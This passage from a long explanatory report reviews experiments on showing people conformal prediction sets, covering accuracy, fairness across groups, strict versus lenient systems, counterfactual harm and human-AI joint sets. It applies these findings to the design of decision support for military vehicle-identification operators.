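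The doctors thus followed much the same pattern as the members of the public with ImageNet photographs. People do best with a single answer when it is right, but a list helps them when that answer would have been wrong. If a six-label vehicle classifier is right on 95% of images, a small loss on those images could outweigh a large gain on the other 5%. Sets could help much more with a classifier that is right 60% of the time.

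### The comparison nobody has run

As of late 2026, no published trial appears to compare prediction sets with well-calibrated scores. Babbar and colleagues showed the top answer without a score, and Zhang and colleagues used scores that were calibrated only for clean photographs. The trial by Cresswell and colleagues, described in the next section, compares sets with other kinds of help. Some later papers have studied the question without new participants. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), on when a system should show its set at all, reuses answers that people gave in earlier experiments. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* uses the two simulated operators described earlier, the expert and the random guesser.

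The closest recent evidence comes from a test of probabilities without sets. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose the missing panel in visual patterns. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its probability for every option. Each group had 20 people, and each person solved ten puzzles, which the researchers selected so that the AI was right on six.

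People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Those who saw the AI's answer with its probabilities solved 60.5%, the highest figure in the trial, but their lead over those who saw only the answer was small enough to be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time. In a second experiment, which used logic questions from a law school admission test, probabilities gave no advantage. People solved 47.0% of the questions with them and 48.5% with the answer alone, both below the 60% they would have reached by always accepting the AI's answer.

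In the visual puzzles, people also seem to have left some of the information in the AI's probabilities unused. Cohen and colleagues took the answers of the group that had seen the probabilities and applied a simple rule afterwards, replacing the person's answer with the AI's whenever the gap between the AI's two highest probabilities was large. This raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. They treat the figure as a benchmark because they did not test the rule on a separate group. The result is still a reason not to assume that operators will use a calibrated score well just because they can see it.

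## Experiments comparing sets with no help and with other sets

A prediction set might help people because it offers alternatives, or because its length shows how unsure the model is. Jesse Cresswell and three colleagues designed the trial in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) to separate these two effects. One group got no help, another always saw the model's three highest-ranked labels, and a third saw conformal sets. The three-label list offers alternatives, but its length can't show how unsure the model is because it never changes.

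The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. They recruited 450 people online and assigned 50 to each combination of task and display. In the first task, people identified household objects photographed from awkward angles (ObjectNet), with each photograph shown for 0.22 seconds. In the second, they chose the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment (GoEmotions). In the third, they chose what kind of thing a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as a company or a politician (Few-NERD). Each person answered 100 questions about objects or 50 about text.

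The researchers measured how often the top three labels left out the true label on calibration data, then used that figure as the error rate for the conformal sets so that both kinds of set would have similar coverage. The table shows how the models performed on the test data.

| Task | Possible labels | Top answer correct | True label in list of three | True label in set | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
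| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 20 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

The test items were drawn at random from the same source as the calibration data, so the coverage guarantee applied. This is an advantage over the early trial by Babbar and colleagues, who picked the photographs themselves. However, the screen used the same misleading wording as that trial. In the emotion task, for example, it showed a 92% probability that the displayed set contained the answer.

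### Accuracy, speed and reliance

People did better on all three tasks with conformal sets than with lists of three. The table gives the effect sizes as Cohen's d, the measure used in the cardiologists' trial.

| Comparison | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of three over no help | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Set over no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Set over list of three | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

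Only the effect size of 0.3 in the first row could plausibly be due to chance. In the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with lists of three, a difference of 3.7 percentage points for an effect size of 0.4. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with sets did better than about 66% of those with lists in that task, and better than about 76% in the name task.

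The researchers departed from their registered plan by replacing a collection of Twitter messages, many of which turned out to be in other languages, and by comparing pairs of groups with t-tests instead of an analysis of variance. They also tested for a difference only in the expected direction. Testing in both directions would double the p-values, but those for the improvement of sets over lists would still be below 0.05. These changes don't seem to weaken the main finding.

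Sets narrow the choice but take time to read, and their effect on speed was mixed. People with sets were clearly faster than both other groups in the name task, with an effect size of 0.9 against each. They also had the lowest average time in the object task, but those differences could be due to chance. In the emotion task, people without help were fastest on average.

People usually answered from the labels they were shown, although they could choose any label.

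| Task | Coverage stated on screen | Answers from the list of three | Answers from the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The researchers suggest that sets of varying length may better convey when to trust them, because the rates for sets were so close to the stated coverage. But matching averages don't show that people rejected the right sets. Someone could answer outside 8% of the sets and still accept most of the sets that omitted the true label. People also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn how reliable the display was. An operator who gets the correct answer days later, or never, would have less chance to learn this.

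### Why one-label sets carried most of the gain

Sets had their largest advantage over the other displays, and saved people the most time, when they contained a single label. If the set was {sandal}, the person only had to accept or reject one suggestion. For the same photograph, the list of three added two labels that were probably wrong.

People were more accurate with short sets partly because those items were easier. People without help also did worse on the items that produced long sets, so people and models found many of the same items hard. To show that length itself matters, researchers have to change the sets while keeping the items and the model the same.

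In a follow-up with 50 new people, the researchers adjusted the settings for the emotion task so that the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, with the same model and target coverage. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of any given length, but fewer sets had only one label. This fits the idea that set length affects accuracy, although the margins of error are large enough that chance could explain the 2.2-point drop.

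Another follow-up, with 100 new people, replaced the model in the object task with a weaker one, whose top answer was right 61.1% of the time instead of 83.3%. People with sets benefited much more from the stronger model than people with lists of three did. The stronger model produced many more one-label sets, while the fixed lists always had three labels. The researchers had not registered either follow-up in advance and did not test the differences statistically.

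Shorter lists may also explain why Cresswell's trial favoured sets more clearly than the trial by Zhang and colleagues, in which sets averaged 34 labels and did little better than a list of ten with scores. Neither display in Cresswell's trial showed scores or the model's ranking, so the result supports short conformal sets over fixed lists of three when people see only the labels.

No group in the trial saw the usual display, a single answer with a confidence score, so the trial doesn't show that sets beat it. A set that contains only "sandal", under a line stating 94% coverage, looks much like that display. Some of the gain over lists of three may therefore come from showing one answer when the model is confident, which the usual display does every time. The trial can't show how much the longer sets added.

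### When the model did better alone

On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was more accurate than people were with any of the displays. It was right 67.2% of the time in the emotion task, 8 percentage points more than people with conformal sets, and 91.1% of the time in the name task. An organisation that cared only about average accuracy on those tasks would have done better to use the model alone.

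The sets contained the true emotion 91.8% of the time, but in about a third of cases people chose a wrong label even though the set included the right one. They might have done better if they had known which label the model ranked first, since always choosing that label would have been right 67.2% of the time. The display hid the ranking by listing the labels in menu order.

The emotion task also favoured the model in a way that an operator's work may not, because the "correct" emotion was the one that earlier annotators had chosen. The model had trained on other comments labelled in the same project, while people had to guess those annotators' judgements from only 20 practice questions and the feedback they received along the way. The correct answer depends much less on the annotator when an operator has to decide whether a vehicle is a tank.

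In the object task, by contrast, people without help were more accurate than the model, which scored 83.3%, even though they saw each photograph for less than a quarter of a second. Sets improved their average accuracy further. The model's accuracy varied more between classes of object than people's did. On classes where the model was poor, such as batteries and buckets, people tended to do worse with sets than without them, which the higher average can conceal. On classes where the model was better than people, such as candles and sandals, people tended to improve with sets, and were sometimes more accurate than either people or the model alone.

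### A second series on who benefits

That pattern led Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) to run new trials testing whether sets help some groups in the data more than others. They recruited 600 people, 200 for each of three tasks, and each person answered 50 questions. Their paper, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

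In the first task, participants saw a photograph of a person for one second and chose that person's occupation from 20 options. In the second, they chose one of ten occupations for the subject of a short biography, and in the third, one of eight emotions for an actor's recorded voice. The groups were four categories of apparent age in the first task, and women and men in the other two. They describe the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, not the participants.

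For each task, the researchers assigned 50 people to each of four treatments:

- no help
- "average-k" sets, which include every label whose softmax value exceeds a cutoff chosen to produce a certain average length
- ordinary conformal sets, with one threshold for everybody
- Mondrian sets, with a separate threshold for each group

All the sets were designed for 90% coverage. Average-k sets have the same form as conformal sets that use one minus softmax as the score, but their cutoff lacks the conformal guarantee.

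The researchers measured benefit with odds ratios. If people without help are right 60% of the time, their odds of a correct answer are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.37 raises those odds to about 2.06, or 67% accuracy. A ratio of 0.91 lowers them to 1.37, or 58% accuracy. The statistical model accounted for each person answering many questions and for some items being harder than others. In the table, the "gap" rows divide the highest odds ratio by the lowest, so 1 means all groups benefited equally.

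| Task and group | Average-k | One threshold | Threshold for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: younger | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs: middle | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs: older | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs: age unknown | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| **Gap, photographs** | **1.11** | **1.26** | **1.51** |
| Biographies: women | 1.91 | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies: men | 1.42 | 1.63 | 1.44 |
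| **Gap, biographies** | **1.34** | **1.12** | **1.33** |
| Voices: women | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Voices: men | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.12 |
| **Gap, voices** | **1.02** | **1.01** | **1.28** |

Separate thresholds produced a wider gap in benefit than a single threshold on all three tasks. In the photograph task, they may have made people less accurate than they were with no help when the subject was older or of unknown age, although chance could explain both results.

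### Why equal coverage widened the gap

Suppose one group is harder for a model to classify than another. With a single threshold, the easier group usually gets more than 90% coverage and the harder one less. To bring both to 90%, engineers have to raise the threshold for the harder group, which lengthens its sets, and lower it for the easier group, which shortens its sets. The easier group then gets more one-label sets, which help people most, and people judging the harder group have more wrong labels to consider. The next table shows the largest differences between groups before and after this change.

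| Task | Coverage gap, one threshold | Coverage gap, separate thresholds | Set size gap, one threshold | Set size gap, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11.4 points | 2.6 points | 0.75 labels | 3.16 labels |
| Biographies | 2.7 points | 0.0 points | 0.03 labels | 0.43 labels |
| Voices | 3.9 points | 0.6 points | 0.07 labels | 0.71 labels |

Cresswell and colleagues then compared the groups that gained most and least accuracy under each treatment. The gap in accuracy gains was strongly correlated with differences in set size and in the share of one-label sets, but not with differences in coverage or in how often people chose an answer from the set. They therefore propose equalizing the average set size or the number of one-label sets across groups, instead of equalizing coverage.

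The correlation is based on only nine combinations of task and treatment, and the average-k results don't fit it well, so set size can't be the only cause of the gaps in benefit. For biographies, average-k sets differed in size by only 0.01 labels between women and men, but the gap in benefit was 1.34, as wide as with separate thresholds. For photographs, average-k sets differed more in size than ordinary conformal sets did (1.10 labels against 0.75), but the gap in benefit was narrower.

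There is also little data for some groups. Older people appeared in 91 of the 1,400 test photographs, so each participant would have judged about three of them. The gap measure can't fall below 1, so chance variation alone makes any treatment look somewhat unequal. If separate thresholds made no difference, they would still produce the wider gap on all three tasks about one time in eight. The finding is worth taking seriously because its direction is consistent and its mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect isn't established.

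### What equal set sizes would cost

Equal set sizes have a drawback of their own, because the harder group needs longer sets to reach the same coverage. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, prove that engineers can't in general give groups both equal coverage and equal average set size. If they choose a common size that is too short for the harder group, its coverage falls short by at least:

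shortfall ≥ κ × (average size the group needs for target coverage − common size)

Here κ (kappa) is a lower limit on how much coverage a group gains from each label added to its average set. Suppose clear images need two labels on average for 90% coverage, hazy images need four, and κ is 0.05 for both. If engineers give both groups three labels on average, coverage is at most 85% for hazy images and at least 95% for clear ones. The operator's sets then omit the true label at least three times as often for hazy images as for clear ones.

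*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested more methods, using AI models to answer in place of people. One, backward conformal prediction, limits the size of each set and lets coverage vary. Another, label-clustered prediction, groups labels of similar difficulty and gives each group its own threshold, without using the person's age or gender. The table shows results from two of the paper's four tasks, with the gap in benefit given as a percentage above equality.

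| Task and method | Coverage gap | Set size gap | Accuracy | Gap in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: one threshold | 10.7 points | 0.74 | 76.9% | 9.0% |
| Photographs: threshold for each group | 3.0 points | 2.68 | 77.1% | 37.7% |
| Photographs: limited length | 8.9 points | 0.05 | 75.5% | 8.5% |
| Photographs: label clusters | 7.5 points | 0.36 | 78.8% | 13.5% |
| Voices: one threshold | 5.6 points | 0.04 | 44.3% | 10.5% |
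| Voices: threshold for each group | 0.6 points | 0.58 | 44.6% | 79.2% |
| Voices: limited length | 8.3 points | 0.01 | 39.2% | 17.0% |
| Voices: label clusters | 2.2 points | 0.01 | 46.2% | 12.1% |

Without sets, the AI models were right on 74.0% of the photographs and 21.1% of the voices. Limiting length made set sizes almost equal but left coverage gaps of 8 to 9 points and improved accuracy less than the other methods did. Its sets were also longer on average (for photographs, 3.5 labels against 2.6 with one threshold), so their length, rather than their equal size, may explain the smaller improvement. Label clusters look like a better compromise. In the voice task they kept the gaps in both coverage and set size small, which suggests that the conflict between equal coverage and equal set size can be mild when groups are similar in difficulty.

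Liu and colleagues conclude that equal set sizes are associated with fairer results and equal coverage with less fair ones. Separate thresholds were less fair than a single one in both their human trials and their tests with AI models, but the model results aren't independent confirmation because the researchers corrected them partly to match the human pattern. The correction was for the models answering from the set more often than people did. Without it, the result for biographies was reversed, with a gap of 27.4% for a single threshold and 9.9% for separate ones. No trial has yet measured the results of giving people sets deliberately built to be equal in size.

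### If the groups are vehicles or weather

None of these trials grouped images by weather, sensor or military vehicle, so any conclusions for operators are inferences. People of different ages have a claim to equal treatment, but that reason for equality doesn't apply to hazy and clear images. An operator's organisation presumably wants to reduce harmful errors, even if that means the sets help more in some conditions than in others.

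In the earlier example, one threshold covers 94% of clear images and 74% of hazy ones. Separate thresholds would bring both to 90%, with shorter sets in clear weather and longer ones in haze. The human trials suggest that the operator would then gain most in clear weather, where help is least needed, and might gain little or nothing in haze. Equal set sizes would probably make the sets for hazy images shorter than under the single threshold and push their coverage below 74%. Since people usually answer from the set, many of the sets that omit the correct answer would lead to wrong reports.

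Equal coverage seems the safer starting point when a wrong report could lead someone to fire on an ambulance. The longer sets in haze are then a reason to allow more time, ask for a second look or improve the classifier on hazy images. If misses do little harm and the operator has only seconds, shorter sets may be worth the lower coverage. Either way, engineers would need to measure coverage, set size and operators' accuracy separately for each condition.

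A comparison by weather can still mislead. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Tilted Mondrian* that differences in the makeup of groups can reverse a comparison of set sizes. Suppose infrared sets average 2 labels at short range and 5 at long range, while daylight sets average 1.5 and 4.5. If 80% of infrared images but only 20% of daylight images are at short range, the overall averages are 2.6 for infrared and 3.9 for daylight. Infrared then looks easier, although its sets are larger at both ranges. Equal overall coverage for the two sensors could also hide a shortfall in coverage at long range. The paper's method adjusts the scores to reduce such differences while keeping the coverage guarantee for each main group.

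Raising the threshold for one class of object, as in the earlier ambulance example, also lengthens some sets for other vehicles, so operators looking at tanks and trucks sometimes have more labels to consider.

Whether the benefit outweighs that drawback depends on the operator's skill. Raising coverage of ambulances would directly help someone like the simulated expert in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, and the extra label on a tank's set would do no harm. But that extra label might lead a less skilled operator to start reporting tanks as ambulances. The trials with the general public can't show which of these two operators a trained one would resemble.

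## Experiments that confine the person to the set

Most of the trials described so far used lenient systems, which let people give an answer outside the set. If a strict system shows {tank, carrier, truck}, the operator can't report an ambulance, even after noticing a red cross on the roof.

The advantage of a strict system is that the operator doesn't have to judge when to distrust the set. Leaving aside empty sets, the operator's accuracy depends on two things:

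accuracy = coverage × share of right answers when the set contains the true label

A lower error rate raises coverage but makes the sets longer, and people tend to choose less accurately from long sets. Suppose that when a set contains the true label, operators choose it 96% of the time at 85% coverage, 92% at 95% coverage and 80% at 99% coverage. Their overall accuracy would be 82%, 87% and 79%. The best of these error rates is therefore 5%, but engineers can't know that without measuring how people choose.

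### Tuning the error rate to people

The first version of this idea used simulated people. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, a 2023 paper by Eleni Straitouri and three colleagues, predicted people's choices with a formula. If someone looking at a carrier says "carrier" 60% of the time, "tank" 30% and "truck" 10%, the formula keeps those proportions among the labels left in the set. If the set is {tank, carrier}, the person would say "carrier" 60/90, or 67%, of the time. The researchers then chose the error rate that gave the simulated person the highest accuracy.

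*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) used people's real answers instead of the formula. The study recruited 2,751 people online, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs. Each photograph was distorted with visual noise and showed one of 16 things, such as a truck, a dog or a bottle. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier's top answer was right 84.8%.

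The researchers used 120 of the photographs for calibration, which allows only 120 different thresholds. They collected answers for every set these thresholds could produce, so they could work out people's accuracy at every error rate. In the strict version, the screen offered only the labels in the set. The lenient version added an "Other" option, which let people pick a label outside the set. When a set was empty, both versions offered all 16 labels.

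People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive error rate, though the paper plots the two accuracies without listing the numbers. At high error rates, more of the sets were empty, so accuracy with both versions approached that of people working alone.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the difference in accuracy by comparing two counts from the lenient version. People found the right answer outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. This comparison overstates the harm of leniency, because some of those wrong answers were in the set and a strict system would have allowed them too. The measured difference in accuracy is better evidence for strictness than this comparison.

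Some of the strict version's advantage probably comes from one-label sets, which leave the person nothing to decide. The classifier was more accurate than people, so letting it label the images it was most confident about would tend to raise accuracy. A simpler system could do much the same by accepting the classifier's answer whenever its score was high and giving the person a free choice on the rest. The study didn't test such a system, so it can't show how much the longer sets contributed.

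### Learning about many settings from one answer

The study cost £7,150 with members of the public, and collecting answers for every possible set would cost far more with trained operators. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore developed a faster search for the best error rate. It assumes that a person who picks the true label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it, so a person who fails with one set would also have failed with any larger one. They call this assumption counterfactual monotonicity.

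Suppose the vehicle is a carrier and the classifier ranks the labels tank, carrier, truck and then the other three. If an operator sees {tank, carrier, truck} and answers correctly, the assumption implies that the operator would also have been right with {tank, carrier}. A strict system would have forced an error with {tank}. Only the results for longer sets remain unknown. If the operator answers "truck" instead, the assumption implies that every longer set would also have led to an error, so only the result for {tank, carrier} remains unknown.

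The search uses this by starting with the middle setting of the 120. One answer reveals what would have happened at roughly half of the settings or more, and the search then tries the middle of the remainder on the next image. It needs about seven answers to get a result for every setting, where an ordinary search would need 120. For each setting, it then calculates a range:

share of right answers ± √(2 × ln T / number of results for that setting)

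Here T is the planned number of answers. The search drops a setting when the top of that setting's range is below the bottom of another's. With 1,080 answers, the margin is at least 11 percentage points either way, so a search of that length can rule out only settings much worse than the best. A variant that always tries the setting with the highest upper limit did better in the tests, but the researchers have not proved a guarantee for it. People were more accurate with the setting this variant found than with the one chosen using the earlier paper's simulated people.

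Nobody can test the assumption directly, because the same person can't see the same image for the first time with two different sets. The researchers confirmed a weaker version. On average, people are more accurate with smaller sets that contain the true label, except on images so easy that set size hardly matters. The researchers also deliberately broke the assumption by shuffling the right and wrong answers for each image among the sets that contained its true label. Even when they did this for every image, the variant's setting gave accuracy only 3.8% below the best available.

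Like the online methods described earlier, the search needs the true label after every answer. An organisation could run it during training exercises, where instructors know what each vehicle is, and keep the chosen error rate fixed afterwards. The result would apply only to images and operators like those in the exercises.

### When the set takes away a right answer

A strict system can raise average accuracy and still cause errors that the operator would not have made alone. Suppose an operator correctly labels 760 of 1,000 vehicle images without help and 900 with a strict system. The sets omit the true label for 50 images, 20 of which the operator would have labelled correctly alone. Accuracy rises by 14 percentage points, but the system causes at least 20 new errors.

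Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, a set that contains the true label never spoils a right answer, so:

harm = share of cases in which the person alone is right and the set omits the true label

Engineers can estimate this before anyone uses the system. They ask people to label the calibration images without help, and then count how many of the right answers each threshold would have ruled out. The method applies conformal risk control to this count and accepts a threshold if:

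(number of right answers ruled out + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ harm limit

With 120 calibration images and one unaided answer for each, a threshold can rule out at most five right answers if the limit is 5%, and none if the limit is 1%.

The researchers tested the method with five classifiers on unaided answers from 145 people, leaving out the most distorted photographs because people did poorly on them. They also tested it on the answers from the earlier study. Every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm. On the most distorted of the remaining photographs, the most accurate systems exceeded the 1% limit, so an organisation would have had to give up some accuracy to meet it. The paper plots this trade-off but doesn't state how many percentage points of accuracy would be lost. On less distorted photographs, there was almost no trade-off.

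The method depends heavily on the assumption. If engineers rely only on the weaker version, which they can check, they also have to count every case in which the person alone is wrong and the set contains the true label toward the upper limit on harm. With one of the classifiers, this raised the limit to about 23% at every setting, roughly the share of images that people got wrong on their own, so the guarantee would be of little use.

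The definition also treats all errors as equally bad. An operator who can't report an ambulance may cause a death, while one who can't report a bus may cause only confusion. Straitouri and colleagues suggest that later work weight errors by their consequences. Until then, engineers could at least count ambulance cases separately when they measure harm.

### Why the most accurate set may omit the likeliest label

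Tuning the error rate finds the best threshold, but with the usual scores, every threshold produces a set of the classifier's highest-ranked labels down to some point. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* that people may do better with a different kind of set.

The example has three labels, which could be tank, carrier and truck, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When the vehicle is a tank, the person guesses at random among the three labels. When it is a carrier or a truck, the person identifies it correctly 60% of the time and otherwise says "tank". The table uses the same formula for the person's choices as the 2023 paper with simulated people.

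| Set | Chance that it contains the true label | Chance that the person is right |
|---|---|---|
| {tank} | 40% | 40% |
| {tank, carrier} | 75% | 41% |
| {tank, carrier, truck} | 100% | 49% |
| {carrier, truck} | 60% | 60% |

Removing "tank" helps because this person is bad at recognising tanks and often mistakes the other vehicles for them. A conformal set that follows the classifier's ranking could not omit the highest-ranked label and keep the other two.

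De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every case efficiently as the number of labels grows. Guaranteeing even a roughly good solution is also NP-hard. With six vehicle types, a computer can easily check all 63 possible non-empty sets, but 1,000 labels would give far too many to check.

For longer lists of labels, De Toni and colleagues propose a greedy method. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the label that most improves the person's predicted accuracy, or harms it least. It does this first with only the classifier's top label, then with the top two, and so on, and keeps the best set it finds. The person's predicted accuracy with this set is never lower than with a conformal set that follows the same ranking.

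The next table gives the accuracy of simulated people on photographs like those in the human study, at four levels of distortion. The score for the conformal sets is one minus the softmax probability.

| Distortion | Person alone | Classifier alone | With conformal sets | With greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
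| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

Greedy sets added at most 1.4 percentage points over conformal ones. In artificial tasks with ten labels, the advantage was sometimes larger, up to almost 5 points over the best conformal method when the simulated person was weak. There, the greedy sets contained more labels on average but were two to three times less likely to include both the true label and the label the person most often confused with it.

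These results favour the greedy method, because it was given the exact formula that generated the simulated answers. A real operator's habits would differ from any formula and might change with experience. The larger problem for military use is that the method maximises average accuracy and ignores the type of error. With {carrier, truck}, the person in the example would never report a tank, although tanks are the most common vehicle. If operators found "ambulance" the hardest label to recognise, the most accurate sets might leave it out.

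### Narrowing actions in a wildfire game

The same research group has extended strict systems from single answers to series of actions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,600 people to each play ten rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player chooses one burning tile to put out, and the other burning tiles may spread the fire to their neighbours. A tile that the player doesn't put out burns for three steps. The aim is to have as many healthy tiles as possible when the fire ends.

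An AI agent trained on the game scores every burning tile at each step. The system rescales the scores so that the best tile has 1 and the worst has 0, and the player may choose only tiles whose score is within ε of the best. If four tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.60 and 0, an ε of 0.10 leaves the player with the first two, and an ε of 1 allows all four. When ε is close to 0, the player usually has only one choice, so the agent in effect plays the game.

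Players did best with a distance of around 0.1. On average, they did 29.65% better than people who chose freely and 2.31% better than the agent alone, measured by the number of tiles that caught fire, with later losses counting slightly less. The gain over the agent was statistically significant, but the researchers found the best distance using the same games they used to measure the gain, so it may be slightly smaller in new games.

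Most of the improvement over people playing freely came from the agent, which was far better at the game than they were. In this game, an organisation that could let the agent act alone would lose only about 2% by doing so. If legal or ethical reasons required a person to make each choice, narrowing the options would bring that person up to the agent's level. The researchers describe the task as a toy game, and the most players could lose was a bonus for a high score.

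The sets of tiles look like prediction sets but have no coverage guarantee, because that would require calibration cases with known true labels. In the game, nobody knows which tile is best to put out, since that depends on how the fire spreads and on the player's later choices. The distance ε only measures differences between the agent's own scores, so if the agent badly misjudges a fire, the best tile can be missing from the set every time.

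The researchers prove that, with enough games, their search finds a distance nearly as good as the best one. They add a small random boost to every score except the highest, so players' average result changes smoothly as the distance changes. The search can therefore test a few distances, discard the ranges that give poor results and look more closely at the rest. Because the candidates include a distance that gives the agent almost complete control and one that gives the player complete freedom, the best distance should on average be at least as good as either, provided that conditions stay the same.

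### Sets that the person and the AI build together

In strict systems, the AI removes options before the person has considered them. An alternative is for the person to propose a set first. In the method described in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, from October 2025, the AI then removes unlikely labels from the proposal and adds likely ones that the person left out. Engineers set two limits:

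- If the proposal contains the true label, the final set should lose it no more than a share ε of the time.
- If the proposal omits the true label, the final set should include it at least a share 1 − δ of the time.

This leads to two thresholds, a lenient one for labels the person proposed and a stricter one for the others. Suppose a label needs a softmax value of at least 0.05 if the operator proposed it and 0.40 if not. For the ambiguous image from earlier, with tank at 0.48, carrier at 0.31 and truck at 0.16, the operator proposes {truck, bus}. The system keeps truck, drops bus and adds tank but not carrier, so the final set is {tank, truck}.

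To find the thresholds, engineers divide the calibration images by whether the person's proposal contained the true label, then apply the ordinary conformal calculation to each group. The guarantees hold however the person forms the proposals, as long as the person's habits don't change after calibration. An online version adjusts the thresholds if those habits change, for example because operators propose shorter sets once they expect the AI to add missing labels.

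The researchers tested the method on the same noisy photographs. They built each human proposal from the one or two most common labels in existing answers for that photograph. The last column shows how many labels the AI needed on its own to reach about the same coverage as the joint sets.

| Distortion and proposal | Coverage of proposal | Coverage of joint set | Size of joint set | Size with AI alone |
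|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95, one label | 92.6% | 97.6% | 1.43 | 2.27 |
| 95, two labels | 96.1% | 98.3% | 1.77 | 2.10 |
| 125, one label | 72.5% | 88.2% | 1.36 | 1.48 |
| 125, two labels | 80.1% | 90.2% | 1.49 | 1.65 |

For the most distorted photographs, the system aimed to keep at least 95% of the true labels that people proposed and to recover 70% of those they missed. (The paper prints the 0.70 as δ, the failure rate, but the measured coverage fits only if it is the recovery rate, since 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90.)

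These proposals each combine several people's votes, so they are probably better than a single operator's would be. At the highest distortion, the most common answer was right 72.5% of the time, compared with about 60% for individuals. The gain over the AI alone would probably be smaller with a single operator. The experiment found that the joint sets were small and had high coverage, but nobody made a final choice from them, so it did not test whether they lead to better decisions.

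The size of the joint sets also depends on the quality of the AI. In a test on synthetic patient records, a rule-based system took the place of a doctor and supplied pairs of likely diagnoses, which contained the true diagnosis 87% of the time. With GPT-5, the joint sets reached 93% coverage and averaged 1.65 diagnoses. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, they averaged 3.14 at the same coverage.

*Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a conversation in which the person and the AI exchange sets several times and the person gives the final answer. In the experiment, 50 people each estimated the number of shapes in 20 cluttered images. Participants saw an image for one second and gave a range of three whole numbers. They then saw the AI's set, viewed the image again for half a second and revised their range.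 The AI responded with a second set before they gave their final range.

The researchers randomly assigned people to versions with different limits on harm. In the version with a strict limit, people who started with the correct number in their range abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the AI's set included it and 35.3% when it didn't. In a version with a looser limit, people who had missed the correct number found it 35.8% of the time when the AI's set included it and 6.4% when it didn't.

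Images on which the AI erred may also have been harder for people, so the AI's sets may not explain all of these differences. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is stronger evidence. In it, people abandoned correct numbers more often when the researchers allowed the AI to leave the correct number out of its sets more often.

### Whether operators should be able to overrule the set

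The finding by Noorani and colleagues suggests that a set can lead people to abandon a right answer even when they are free to answer outside it. Similarly, in the early trial by Babbar and colleagues, people who saw sets containing only wrong labels chose one of those labels 93% of the time. Letting operators answer outside the set therefore protects them less than a designer might expect.

Whether permission helps on average depends on how often people use it well. Let c be the coverage. Let a be the share of sets containing the true label from which an operator would have chosen correctly, but instead gives a wrong answer from outside the set. Let b be the share of sets omitting the true label for which the operator finds it anyway. A lenient system gives higher accuracy when:

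b × (1 − c) > a × c

Suppose a is 2%. At 95% coverage, letting operators answer outside the set would beat a strict system only if they found the right answer for more than 38% of the sets that omit it. In the trial by Babbar and colleagues they did so at most 7% of the time, so a strict system would do better. If haze lowers coverage to 78%, as in the earlier example, the required share falls to about 7%, and the two systems are roughly equal. At the 30% coverage that Correia and Louizos measured on severely damaged ImageNet pictures, the required share is below 1%.

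The evidence for strict systems comes only from stable conditions. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used photographs with the same level of distortion for calibration and testing, and every photograph showed one of the 16 listed things. They leave changes in conditions to later work. An operator may face new weather, a new sensor or a vehicle that isn't on the list. A strict system would then force a wrong answer more often, or every time if the vehicle isn't listed. The operator may also have information the model lacks, such as the radio message about a medical convoy.

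Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez defend strict systems by pointing out that aircraft already prevent pilots from taking certain actions. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an aircraft's limits typically stop a pilot from doing something dangerous, such as flying too slowly, while a strict set stops an operator from reporting what they see if a classifier gave it a low score. If the classifier is wrong, the restriction makes the operator report something false.

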